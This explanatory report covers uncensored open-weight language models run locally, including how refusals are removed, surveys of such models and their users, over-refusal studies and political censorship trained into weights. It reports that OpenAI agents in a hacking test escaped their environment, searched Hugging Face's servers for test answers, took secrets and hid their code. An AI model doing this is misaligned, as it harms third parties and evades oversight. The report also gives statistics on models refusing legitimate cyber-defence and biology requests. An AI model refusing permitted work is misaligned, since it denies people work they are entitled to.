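# Uncensored language models run locally: user control, legal responsibility and open weights

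## What is an uncensored model that runs on your own machine?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it a fragment at a time. Most people use one through a company's website or app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The model runs on the company's computers, and the company decides which requests it will serve. Since 2023, developers such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have also published models as files that anyone can download and run on their own computer, with no account or internet connection. Other people alter some of those files so that the model no longer refuses requests, and publish the altered copies as "uncensored" models.

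A user who runs such a copy at home has a great deal of control over it, while the company that trained the original has almost none. This makes it hard to say who should be responsible for what the copy produces.

### Where a refusal comes from

A developer publishes a model as a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The computer splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. In OpenAI's two open-weight models of 2025, that vocabulary has 201,088 entries. The computer then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Local inference means doing this on hardware that the user controls, without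 needing anyone else to take part.

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text, so developers add safety training to teach it to refuse certain requests. People write or rate sample answers, and the training shifts the weights towards the answers they approve of. NPR reported in 2026 that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous ones (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). Safety training changes the weights themselves and doesn't add a separate list of forbidden topics to the file. The refusals therefore come with every download, and anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals.

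External safeguards, by contrast, are the filters, logs, account checks and bans that whoever runs a model puts around it. A company may screen each request before it reaches the model, screen the answer before it reaches the customer, and close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware. These safeguards run on the company's computers, so a person who downloads the weights gets none of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with its open-weight models, warns that businesses will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products.

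An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it refuses few or no requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, uses a similar definition. It covers the deliberate removal of refusals trained into the weights but not the removal of external filters, which are not part of the model file.

"Uncensored" is also the makers' own word, and it is a loaded one because it implies that every refusal is censorship. Researchers mostly have to rely on this label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a study of these models in cybercrime, started from 1,825 models that were either listed in a directory of uncensored models or tagged "Uncensored" on their descriptive pages. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had another language model sort the results, with no human check on the sorting. Neither method measured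 how often each model refused requests. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cite, did measure behaviour and found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, which means they still did not comply with about a quarter.

### Open weights are less than open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term is too generous for most of them. It comes from a software movement. According to *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026), the movement's founders wanted users to be free to run, study and modify a program, and to share both the original and modified versions. Those freedoms depended on having the source code. In a language model, several things could count as source code: the training code, the training data, the weights that training produces, and the code that runs the model.

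The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open source software, sets demanding requirements in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. A developer must release the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and all the training data that it can legally share. For data that it cannot share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. Young correctly describes the training data as a key element of this definition but omits this exception. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, although anyone could already download both.

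In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers agreed a non-binding text in Paris that sets out a scale of AI openness (G7, 2026). At the top is open-source AI released with all its training data. At the next level, the developer may describe data that it cannot release. Below that, "Open Weights AI" comes with weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence. "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files under a licence that restricts use, for instance by barring commercial use or use in certain countries. The everyday term "open-weight models" covers both of these lower levels.

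Anyone with the weights and some widely available software can run a model locally, copy it and alter its behaviour. Licence restrictions do not prevent this in practice, because they are legal conditions and the file works the same whether or not the user follows them. Without the training data, an outsider cannot check what the model learned from or rebuild it from scratch, but this hardly matters to someone who wants to run it locally.

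### Why one fits on a laptop

The obstacle to local use is memory. Every token the model produces requires a pass through the weights, and reading them from disk each time would be painfully slow, so the computer has to hold them in working memory. The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights, or parameters, needs 16 GB of memory if each weight is stored in 16 bits. A laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold both the model and the operating system. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs only 4 GB, which leaves room for the operating system and the extra memory the model uses to keep track of the conversation.

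Quantisation means storing each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while quantising to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of only 16 levels. Usually a small group of neighbouring weights shares a scaling factor, which reduces the rounding error. The model loses some accuracy, but less than the drop in levels might suggest.

OpenAI's smaller open-weight model provides a check on this arithmetic. OpenAI stores 19.1 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each. If the other 1.8 billion stay at 16 bits, the total is about 13.7 GB. This matches the 12.8 GiB file size that OpenAI lists, since a GiB is slightly larger than a GB. OpenAI gives 16 GB as the minimum memory. The model uses only 3.6 billion parameters to produce each token, which reduces the computing but not the memory needed, because the next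 token may use a different selection.

10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its survey of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which means files of roughly 1.5 to 4 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter. The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a single home computer, although a network of machines with different owners can run one together.

Smaller models tend to be less accurate, and removing their refusals does not change that. The two OpenAI models had similar training and differ mainly in size. At their highest reasoning setting and without tools, the larger one (116.8 billion parameters) correctly answered 80.1% of a set of very hard science questions and the smaller one 71.5%. On a test of realistic health conversations, the larger one scored 57.6 and the smaller one 42.5. A small model without refusals may give a wrong answer as fluently as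 a right one. Removing refusals also cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data. The word "uncensored" describes how willing a model is to answer and does not mean that its answers are true.

### Five roles and one request

Five kinds of party may be involved between a model's training and its use. The developer trains the model and first publishes the weights. A modifier alters published weights to remove refusals, specialise the model or compress the file, and may release the result. A repository stores model files for download. An operator runs a model for other people or as part of its business. The user writes the request and receives the output. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and sometimes a role is unfilled.

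An office manager teaching staff to spot fraud might ask a model to write an email that looks like a bank's security alert and asks the reader to log in. A fraudster who plans to send the email could use the same words to ask for it.

Suppose the manager first types the request into a company's chatbot. The company both develops and operates the model, and the weights never leave its computers. The model may refuse because of its safety training, or a filter may block the answer. Either way, the company can keep a record of the request and the account that sent it. If the company later decides that the model handles such requests badly, it can change the model for every customer at once. It can also close the manager's account.

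If the manager's firm rents a server from a hosting company, installs an open-weight model with its safety training intact and gives the staff access, the firm becomes the operator. The model may still refuse requests, since the developer's training is in the weights, but there are no filters or logs unless the firm sets them up. The developer has no connection to the server and probably does not know that it exists.

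Finally, the manager downloads an uncensored copy to a laptop and asks again. The modifier, who removed the refusals, has no further role, and there is no operator. If the program that runs the model saves past conversations, it saves them on the laptop.

| | Company's chatbot | Open-weight model on a rented server | Uncensored copy on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the request? | The company, through safety training and filters | The firm, through its own filters; the developer's safety training also works until someone alters it | Nobody but the user, apart from any trained refusals that remain |
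| Who can log it? | The company | The firm | The user |
| Who can correct the model? | The company, for all customers at once | The firm, by altering or replacing its copy | The user, by altering or replacing the copy |
| Who can withdraw it? | The company, from one customer or from everyone | The firm; the hosting company, by ending the rental | The user, by deleting the file |

Developers still have some role in the second and third columns. A developer that finds a fault in its published weights can release a better version and urge people to switch, but it cannot make them, and the old copies keep working. A repository can delete a model's page, which stops new downloads from that page but does not affect the files people already have. Downloads may also continue elsewhere. 10a Labs concluded that taking down the original of a popular uncensored model hardly reduces supply, because other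 accounts compress and re-upload it.

### The missing party

The manager has good reasons to like the laptop. The draft stays private, there is no account for a company to close, and the model will behave next year as it does today. But each of these advantages removes something that other people rely on. If the fraudster used a company's chatbot to write the email and emptied someone's savings, the victim's lawyer or the police could ask the company for its records, and a regulator could order it to tighten its filters. If the fraudster used a model on a laptop, they would first have to find the laptop.

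Supporters and critics of open weights largely agree on these facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but also that people can modify them at will, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The benefits are difficult to get without the risks, because a company whose failure would affect every user can also stop a misuse for every user.

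One answer is to divide responsibility in the same way as control. The 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that developers should answer for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for showing where a file came from and that it is intact, builders of products for what they let a model do, and users for deliberate misuse. This works well for the rented server, where the firm is easy to find and has real choices to make about filters and access. It works less well on the laptop, where the user makes almost every choice after the download, because the rule then places most of the responsibility on the one party outsiders cannot observe.

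How much that matters depends on the harm. A fraudulent email has to pass through an email provider, and stolen money through a bank, and both keep records. Other harms involve no such third party. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some altered models respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly encouragement, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social connection. If that conversation takes place on a laptop with no operator, nobody else would know about it unless the user told them.

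## How many of these models exist, and who makes and uses them?

Nobody can count the uncensored models running on private laptops, so researchers count files on public repositories, programs that people build around those files, servers that owners have left open to the internet, and requests that pass through a company. Estimates of the number of published uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because researchers differed in what they treated as one model.

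### Repositories and models

10a Labs searched one large repository with 55 keywords, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and added the full output of 15 accounts it already knew were prolific. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them in a single pass and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The other 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of uncensored models with other models, and 178 datasets that GPT-5 labelled malicious. 10a Labs did not measure GPT-5's error rate. If it was 5%, GPT-5 misclassified almost 900 candidates.

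10a Labs counted repositories, as entries on the site are called, so even 3,471 is not a count of distinct models. If ten people remove the refusals from the same Llama model and each publishes the result, the number of originals rises by ten, although the ten files may behave almost identically. Each compressed copy published in its own repository adds one to the larger total.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the same site up to 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts. He did not separate originals from copies. One of his 18 search terms was "roleplay", which also brings in models trained to play fictional characters without changing their refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the cybercrime study, started from a small set of known uncensored models and found others by applying machine learning to the links between models. According to 10a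 Labs, the total reached 11,000.

| Study | Cut-off | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Entries holding an original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | All related entries, including copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Entries matching a keyword, originals and copies together | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Models that a machine-learning system judged to be uncensored | About 11,000 |

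These totals are going out of date quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool that automates the removal of refusals came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of the FT's report. That is more models than all the originals that 10a Labs found, by any method, in 26 months. On 10a Labs' figures, the tool accounted for just over half of new originals, or roughly 800 by early March. The maker's count is later and may include compressed copies, but he was also describing the success of his own product.

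### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for his 8,608 entries, with no figures for 837 of them. By the same date, a single ordinary model with 7 billion parameters from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, had 38.4 million downloads. The site held more than 2 million models, so his entries made up less than half a percent of them.

Nobody can work out how many people 43.1 million downloads represent. Someone who rents a new server every morning may download the same model each time. Automated software does the same on a larger scale. One widely used program for running models downloads a particular small model whenever its developers test new code, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous study under peer review, reduces this overcounting by using the site's internal records, which count at most one download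 per user per model per day. It still treats downloads only as a rough guide to attention and reuse. Downloads can also undercount users, since one download can serve a whole office and people can pass a file on by memory stick.

### Who makes the files

10a Labs divide modifiers into producers, who remove a model's refusals, and repackagers (or "redistributors", in their terms), who compress the modified model. Application developers then build chatbots and other programs on the compressed files. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 repackagers. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models.

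Of the producers, 61% published a single uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. This may slightly overstate the concentration, because 10a Labs collected everything from 15 prolific accounts but found the others mainly through keywords. Sokhansanj judged from account names that most producers are individuals or small teams rather than companies.

Models from Chinese developers were the basis for 1% of new uncensored entries in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, 38% of entries were based on Chinese models and 57% on Western ones. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese portion. These shares are weak evidence of where the modifiers live or which countries' models they prefer. The most prolific producer of Chinese-based models used them for 61% of its output, while two other leading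 producers worked mostly from Western models. 10a Labs' explanation is that people modify Qwen because it is popular and easy to get.

Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 2,905, 936 and 364 of the 8,164 compressed copies, or 52% in total. The owner of the account with 364 describes himself as a member of the team behind the largest account, so one team may be responsible for 40% of the copies. The team has taken requests from the public in about 3,000 discussion threads, so users as well as producers influence what it compresses. Uncensored models are a sideline for some repackagers. The account with 364 copies, for example, has converted more than 26,000 models in total.

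10a Labs say that other people repackage each original model 2.4 times on average. One producer, whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, raises this average. Without that producer, it drops to 1.9.

Sokhansanj found that downloads were similarly concentrated, with five accounts responsible for 60.6% and twenty for 85.8%. His abstract wrongly attributes the 60% to the "top 5%" of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats this error and also applies the figure to models instead of downloads.

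Hobbyists supply many of these models, but businesses do too. 10a Labs describe a company that sells access to a range of chatbots and commissioned a well-known producer to make an uncensored model for it. Volunteers then published 73 compressed copies of that model. On GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, 77 projects use either the model or the company's paid service. A user might therefore run the model for free on a laptop or pay the company for access to it.

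### How uncensored they are

Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, giving each 50 requests that a DeepSeek model had drafted and he had edited. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied in full or in part, and its judgement matched his on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

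The 74.1% that 10a Labs quote comes from Sokhansanj's preprint of September 2025, where the figure for unmodified models was 18.8%. His October journal article replaces both numbers. It also shows that such figures depend heavily on the judge. When he used a Llama model instead of GPT-5 to judge whether answers complied, its judgments matched his only 68.3% of the time. Anyone relying on the exact figures should also read the two-page notice on the article that the journal published in January 2026.

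The gap between 80% and 19% is too large to be explained by grading errors, but it does not show that uncensored models answer 80% of dangerous requests. Sokhansanj wrote the list to cover Chinese and EU rules as well as more general harms, so it includes requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty alongside requests for help with phishing and drug-making. Refusing to write the poem would satisfy a Chinese regulator, but many people elsewhere would call it censorship. Compliance with requests for instructions for causing harm, the category closest to what most readers would call dangerous, rose from almost none to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory content.

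Sokhansanj favoured the largest recent model in each family, so the twenty he tested had roughly 14 to 70 billion parameters, while the most common size among the 8,608 entries was about 8 billion. He found no link between size and compliance, but he did not test the small models that most people with a laptop would run. Results also varied considerably between models with similar labels. One modified model complied with nearly every request. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests, and the other four with 18% or less.

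### What people build with them

Published programs give some idea of what people use the models for. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots make up 37% of these, and security tools and programs that process documents make up 16% each. Another 92 applications offer sexual role play or stories, and 9 generate malware. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

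10a Labs also sorted the applications by intent. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning that someone could use them for good or ill. They had no category for harmless applications. A program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model, because 10a Labs regard the choice of such a model as deliberate. Their definition of malicious is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include a good deal that is merely offensive. Even if every security tool and malware generator were malicious, they would account for only 266 of the 411.

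The code of a published security tool rarely shows whether its users are defending networks or breaking into them, because a program that looks for weaknesses is useful for both. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security firm Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals.

It may not have many users of either kind. On GitHub, where people can bookmark a project by giving it a star, the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One group of 109 applications holds more than a third of them. Most of the others look like personal projects, so the 25% is a share of what people have built and a poor measure of how often anyone uses it.

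### What people ask open models to do

The largest source of usage data is OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Role play accounted for about 52% of open-weight traffic and programming for 15–20%, with translation, factual questions and education well behind.

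The "role play" category combines role-playing games, conversations with invented characters and everything that an automatic classifier labelled as adult content, so we cannot tell how much of the 52% is sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role play because content filters constrain them less. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Company-controlled models still handled about 42% of role play on OpenRouter in late 2025, so a lot of role play evidently happens with safeguards in place.

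The classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, so the sample leaves out anyone who refused for the sake of privacy. The shares also measure the amount of text rather than the number of users. Programming requests tend to be several times longer than others, so programming would make up an even smaller share if Aubakirova and colleagues had counted requests. A single company running a popular character-chat service could send more role play through OpenRouter than thousands of individuals.

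Hardly any of this traffic involved uncensored models. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. The 52% is therefore evidence of how people use open-weight models generally. It makes fiction and role play a likely use of uncensored copies, since ordinary models' refusals would get in the way there, but it doesn't measure how often people use them for that.

### The machines nobody can see

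Internet scans come closer to measuring local use. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. A standard installation accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but some owners change the setting or install a version that is open from the start, letting anyone find the machine and list its models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such machines over 293 days. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. That figure is a poor measure of how many machines hold uncensored models, because a model whose refusals have been removed from its weights needs no such instructions, and the scan could not see every machine's instructions.

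The total should be read with the same caution as the download figures. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for these machines daily for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses, but only 16,059 were active on the last day. About a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day. Many internet providers periodically change a home connection's address, so a single computer may account for several of the 152,137.

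Sokhansanj and 10a Labs disagree about how much people use compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed copies made up 47.5% of the entries but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that people mostly use the larger, uncompressed files. If he is right, repackagers matter less than 10a Labs suggest. But he treated any entry without a compression label as uncompressed, and some people may download a file to modify or compress it rather than chat with it. SentinelLABS looked at models already installed on people's machines and found that 72% of the formats used 4 bits per weight and 19% used 16 bits. Its sample includes every kind of model and only badly secured machines, but it fits 10a Labs' view that people who run models themselves rely heavily on compressed copies.

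None of these studies cover models run on a laptop with the standard settings. Aubakirova and colleagues say that people most often run small models themselves, so the use of small models could be growing even while their share of OpenRouter's traffic falls. The people these studies miss probably also differ from the people they count. Someone who writes fraudulent emails has no reason to publish a tool on GitHub, and neither does someone who asks about an embarrassing illness or writes erotica for their own amusement. The share of private use that is malicious could therefore be far above or far below 10a Labs' 25%, and no one has yet found a way to tell which.

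## What does a user gain from controlling the model?

People who defend uncensored local models usually give several reasons: nobody else reads the prompts, nobody can take the model away, and it costs less. They also say that it does lawful work a company's chatbot refuses, avoids political limits set by a developer or a government, and frees a country or an institution from foreign suppliers. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of the literature on local models, makes nearly all of these points but offers few measurements of the benefits.

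Running a model on one's own hardware and removing its refusals are separate decisions, but this list combines their benefits. A lawyer can run an ordinary Llama model on an office computer with every refusal intact, and a company can sell access to an uncensored model through a website and read every prompt. Most of the benefits come from running the model locally, so only the remaining few can support removing refusals.

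### Privacy and cost

Prompts to a local model can stay on the user's machine. Sokhansanj describes researchers who used local models to remove identifying details from radiology reports, and lawyers who fear that a provider's logs could expose a client's secrets or even cause the client to lose legal privilege. This privacy does not require an uncensored model, since a model that refuses to write a phishing email can still anonymise a radiology report.

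The privacy of a locally run model depends on the user setting it up properly. Anyone who can get into the computer can read saved conversations, and a careless setting can let strangers in, as on the exposed machines that SentinelLABS found. A rented server gives less privacy than a laptop because the hosting company owns the hardware.

How much a user saves depends on the hardware they already own. Someone with a suitable laptop pays only for electricity. Someone who spends $2,000 on a new computer to replace a $20-a-month subscription needs more than eight years to recover the money, and will probably have a weaker model. A firm that processes documents all day and pays a provider by the token could recover the price of the hardware much sooner. Sokhansanj accepts that buying new hardware reduces the savings, but expects competition between chipmakers to lower prices.

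### A model that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it had to disable the models for everybody to be sure of complying, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

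Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July after 19 days without it, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had relaxed the controls after two weeks of work with Anthropic. The company's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could fall back on an older one, but they had no say in whether they could use Fable 5.

An order like this cannot affect a file that is already on someone's disk, which gives a hospital or ministry outside the United States a good reason to keep a capable model in-house. The institution is still only partly independent, because it relies on a developer for new versions and on chipmakers for hardware. A government could also stop a developer in its country from releasing new weights, and the most capable American models are not available to download.

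Nobody else will correct a model file stored on the user's own computer. This suits researchers who want to repeat an experiment next year, but not someone asking about this year's tax rules. Removing the model's refusals doesn't change this.

### Lawful requests that models refuse

The best reason to want a model without refusals is that models refuse legitimate requests, which researchers have measured in several fields. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing a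 computer's weak points before an attacker finds them, and for malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no requests about reading logs.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned being on the defending team or having permission, against 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests without those phrases, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attacks because attackers so often make such claims falsely.

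Some of the higher refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues report come from very few requests. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Since the overall rate was 12.2%, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have contained such words, and they account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The highest rate in the study, 50%, comes from about ten requests that used an attacker's vocabulary and also claimed permission. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as refusal, and the models date from 2024.

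Newer models have improved on some tests of over-refusal, which collect harmless requests that look dangerous. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts, most of them from such tests, to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). Refusal rates were near zero on the older tests but between 15% and 45% on a newer one. Developers may have fixed the problem that the older tests measured, or they may have learned to pass those tests. An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals, because the people who write such tests choose prompts that models are likely to refuse.

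On one of the tests, most of the refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate safety classifier that the company runs, not from the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) suspect that something similar explains Anthropic's refusals in biology. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, identical except for the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. They gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

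Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, although this estimate is imprecise because only four of the models were Anthropic's. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, so Weidener and colleagues infer that they came from the service rather than the weights. This is a reasonable guess more than a finding, because a model trained to refuse in stock phrases could look much the same. All five researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they had met such refusals in practice.

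Running a model locally does not guarantee fewer refusals. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, the model that refused most was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which is open-weight. The models that refused least, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, are also open-weight. Each of these three refused only once in 75 attempts on 15 further prompts, written so that any well-trained model ought to refuse them. A biologist with a legitimate project, or someone with a dangerous one, may therefore only need to switch to another ordinary model.

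### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, investigated an attack on its systems. The attackers were AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

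Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible for the attack, describes how staff tried to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models on commercial services, but the work meant pasting real attack commands and malicious code into the prompts, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, these safeguards cannot distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

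The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

A second report, on 27 July, gave more detail. The models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had broken up, scrambled and compressed their code to hide it. Hugging Face says it used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Deciphering the code mattered because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, according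 to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026).

The case is strong evidence for running a capable model on one's own hardware, but weak evidence for removing refusals. noze identifies the model as GLM-5.2, quantised by Nvidia, and none of these accounts mentions anyone removing its refusals. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in September that the model let the team set its own rules about what to block, according to *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, 鲍's Chinese report on his article. An ordinary open-weight model may give an investigator that much freedom, because it runs without the provider's filters and its trained refusals may not cover the task.

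Hugging Face is the only source for much of this account, and its business depends on open models, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own systems before an incident, and said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Other companies went further, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Nvidia announced an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence, and the alliance's members and other companies signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more where attacking is much easier than defending. Amodei has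 an interest too, since his company sells closed models and its safeguards had done the blocking.

Providers could solve part of the problem without open weights by checking who their customers are and relaxing the safeguards for professional investigators. The investigators would still have to send stolen credentials to another company, and they would need approval before the attack began.

### Political limits inside the weights

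Users sometimes run local models to escape censorship, but a developer can train political limits into the weights just as it trains in safety refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, avoided politically sensitive questions about China even when it ran on a private machine without DeepSeek's servers.

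To build their question set, Naseh and colleagues started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news organisation China Digital Times had archived. They drew 96 sensitive topics from these articles, collected questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write 1,164 more. They dropped any question that OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 8B treated as unsafe, so that general safety refusals would not count as political censorship. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030.

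We can't tell from that total how often R1 censors its answers, because Naseh and colleagues discarded every question it answered normally. The questions from GPT-4o give a better idea. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and about 1,030 of them are in the final set, where they make up 10.3% of the total. R1 must therefore have censored nearly nine in ten of them, though GPT-4o wrote them specifically about sensitive topics.

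Only 2.7% of the censored responses were outright refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to the Chinese government. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. A reader who knows little about the subject might take that for a neutral summary, so this kind of censorship is harder to spot than a refusal. Modifying a model only to stop it from refusing may leave this censorship in place.

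Choosing a different model is often the simpler remedy. The three models that Naseh and colleagues used as filters treated none of the 10,030 questions as unsafe, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, is small enough to run on a laptop. Western developers also set political limits, so a user who switches models gets different limits rather than none. Running a model locally is still valuable to a dissident, even if its answers are slanted, because no provider has logs that the authorities could demand.

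### What goes missing with the refusals

Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behavior. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues gave several open-weight chat models standard tests before and after removing their refusals. Most models' scores for general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, consistently fell by a few points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which safety training also covers. The researchers altered these models carefully, so a hobbyist's copy may well lose more.

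The larger loss is in judgement. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates risky requests from harmless ones with a simple subtraction:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refused every high-risk request and no harmless ones would score 1. The best in the study, xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.787. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), and so does one that refuses nothing (0 − 0). Removing the refusals from an over-cautious model therefore doesn't make it better at telling high-risk requests from harmless ones. It stops refusing both the student defending a network and the people it should refuse, as Sokhansanj's tests of altered models showed.

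Developers can also make a model's judgement worse. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at spotting risky requests. This suggests that it was refusing more harmless requests, which users can fairly complain about.

Losing the model's judgement matters more for some users than others. A professional investigator knows why they are analysing malware and can do without the model's opinion. Someone who asks about mixing two medicines may not know that it can be dangerous, and a refusal, though irritating, at least directs them to a pharmacist. An uncensored model may still warn them, but they have less reason to expect it.

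### Whose limits?

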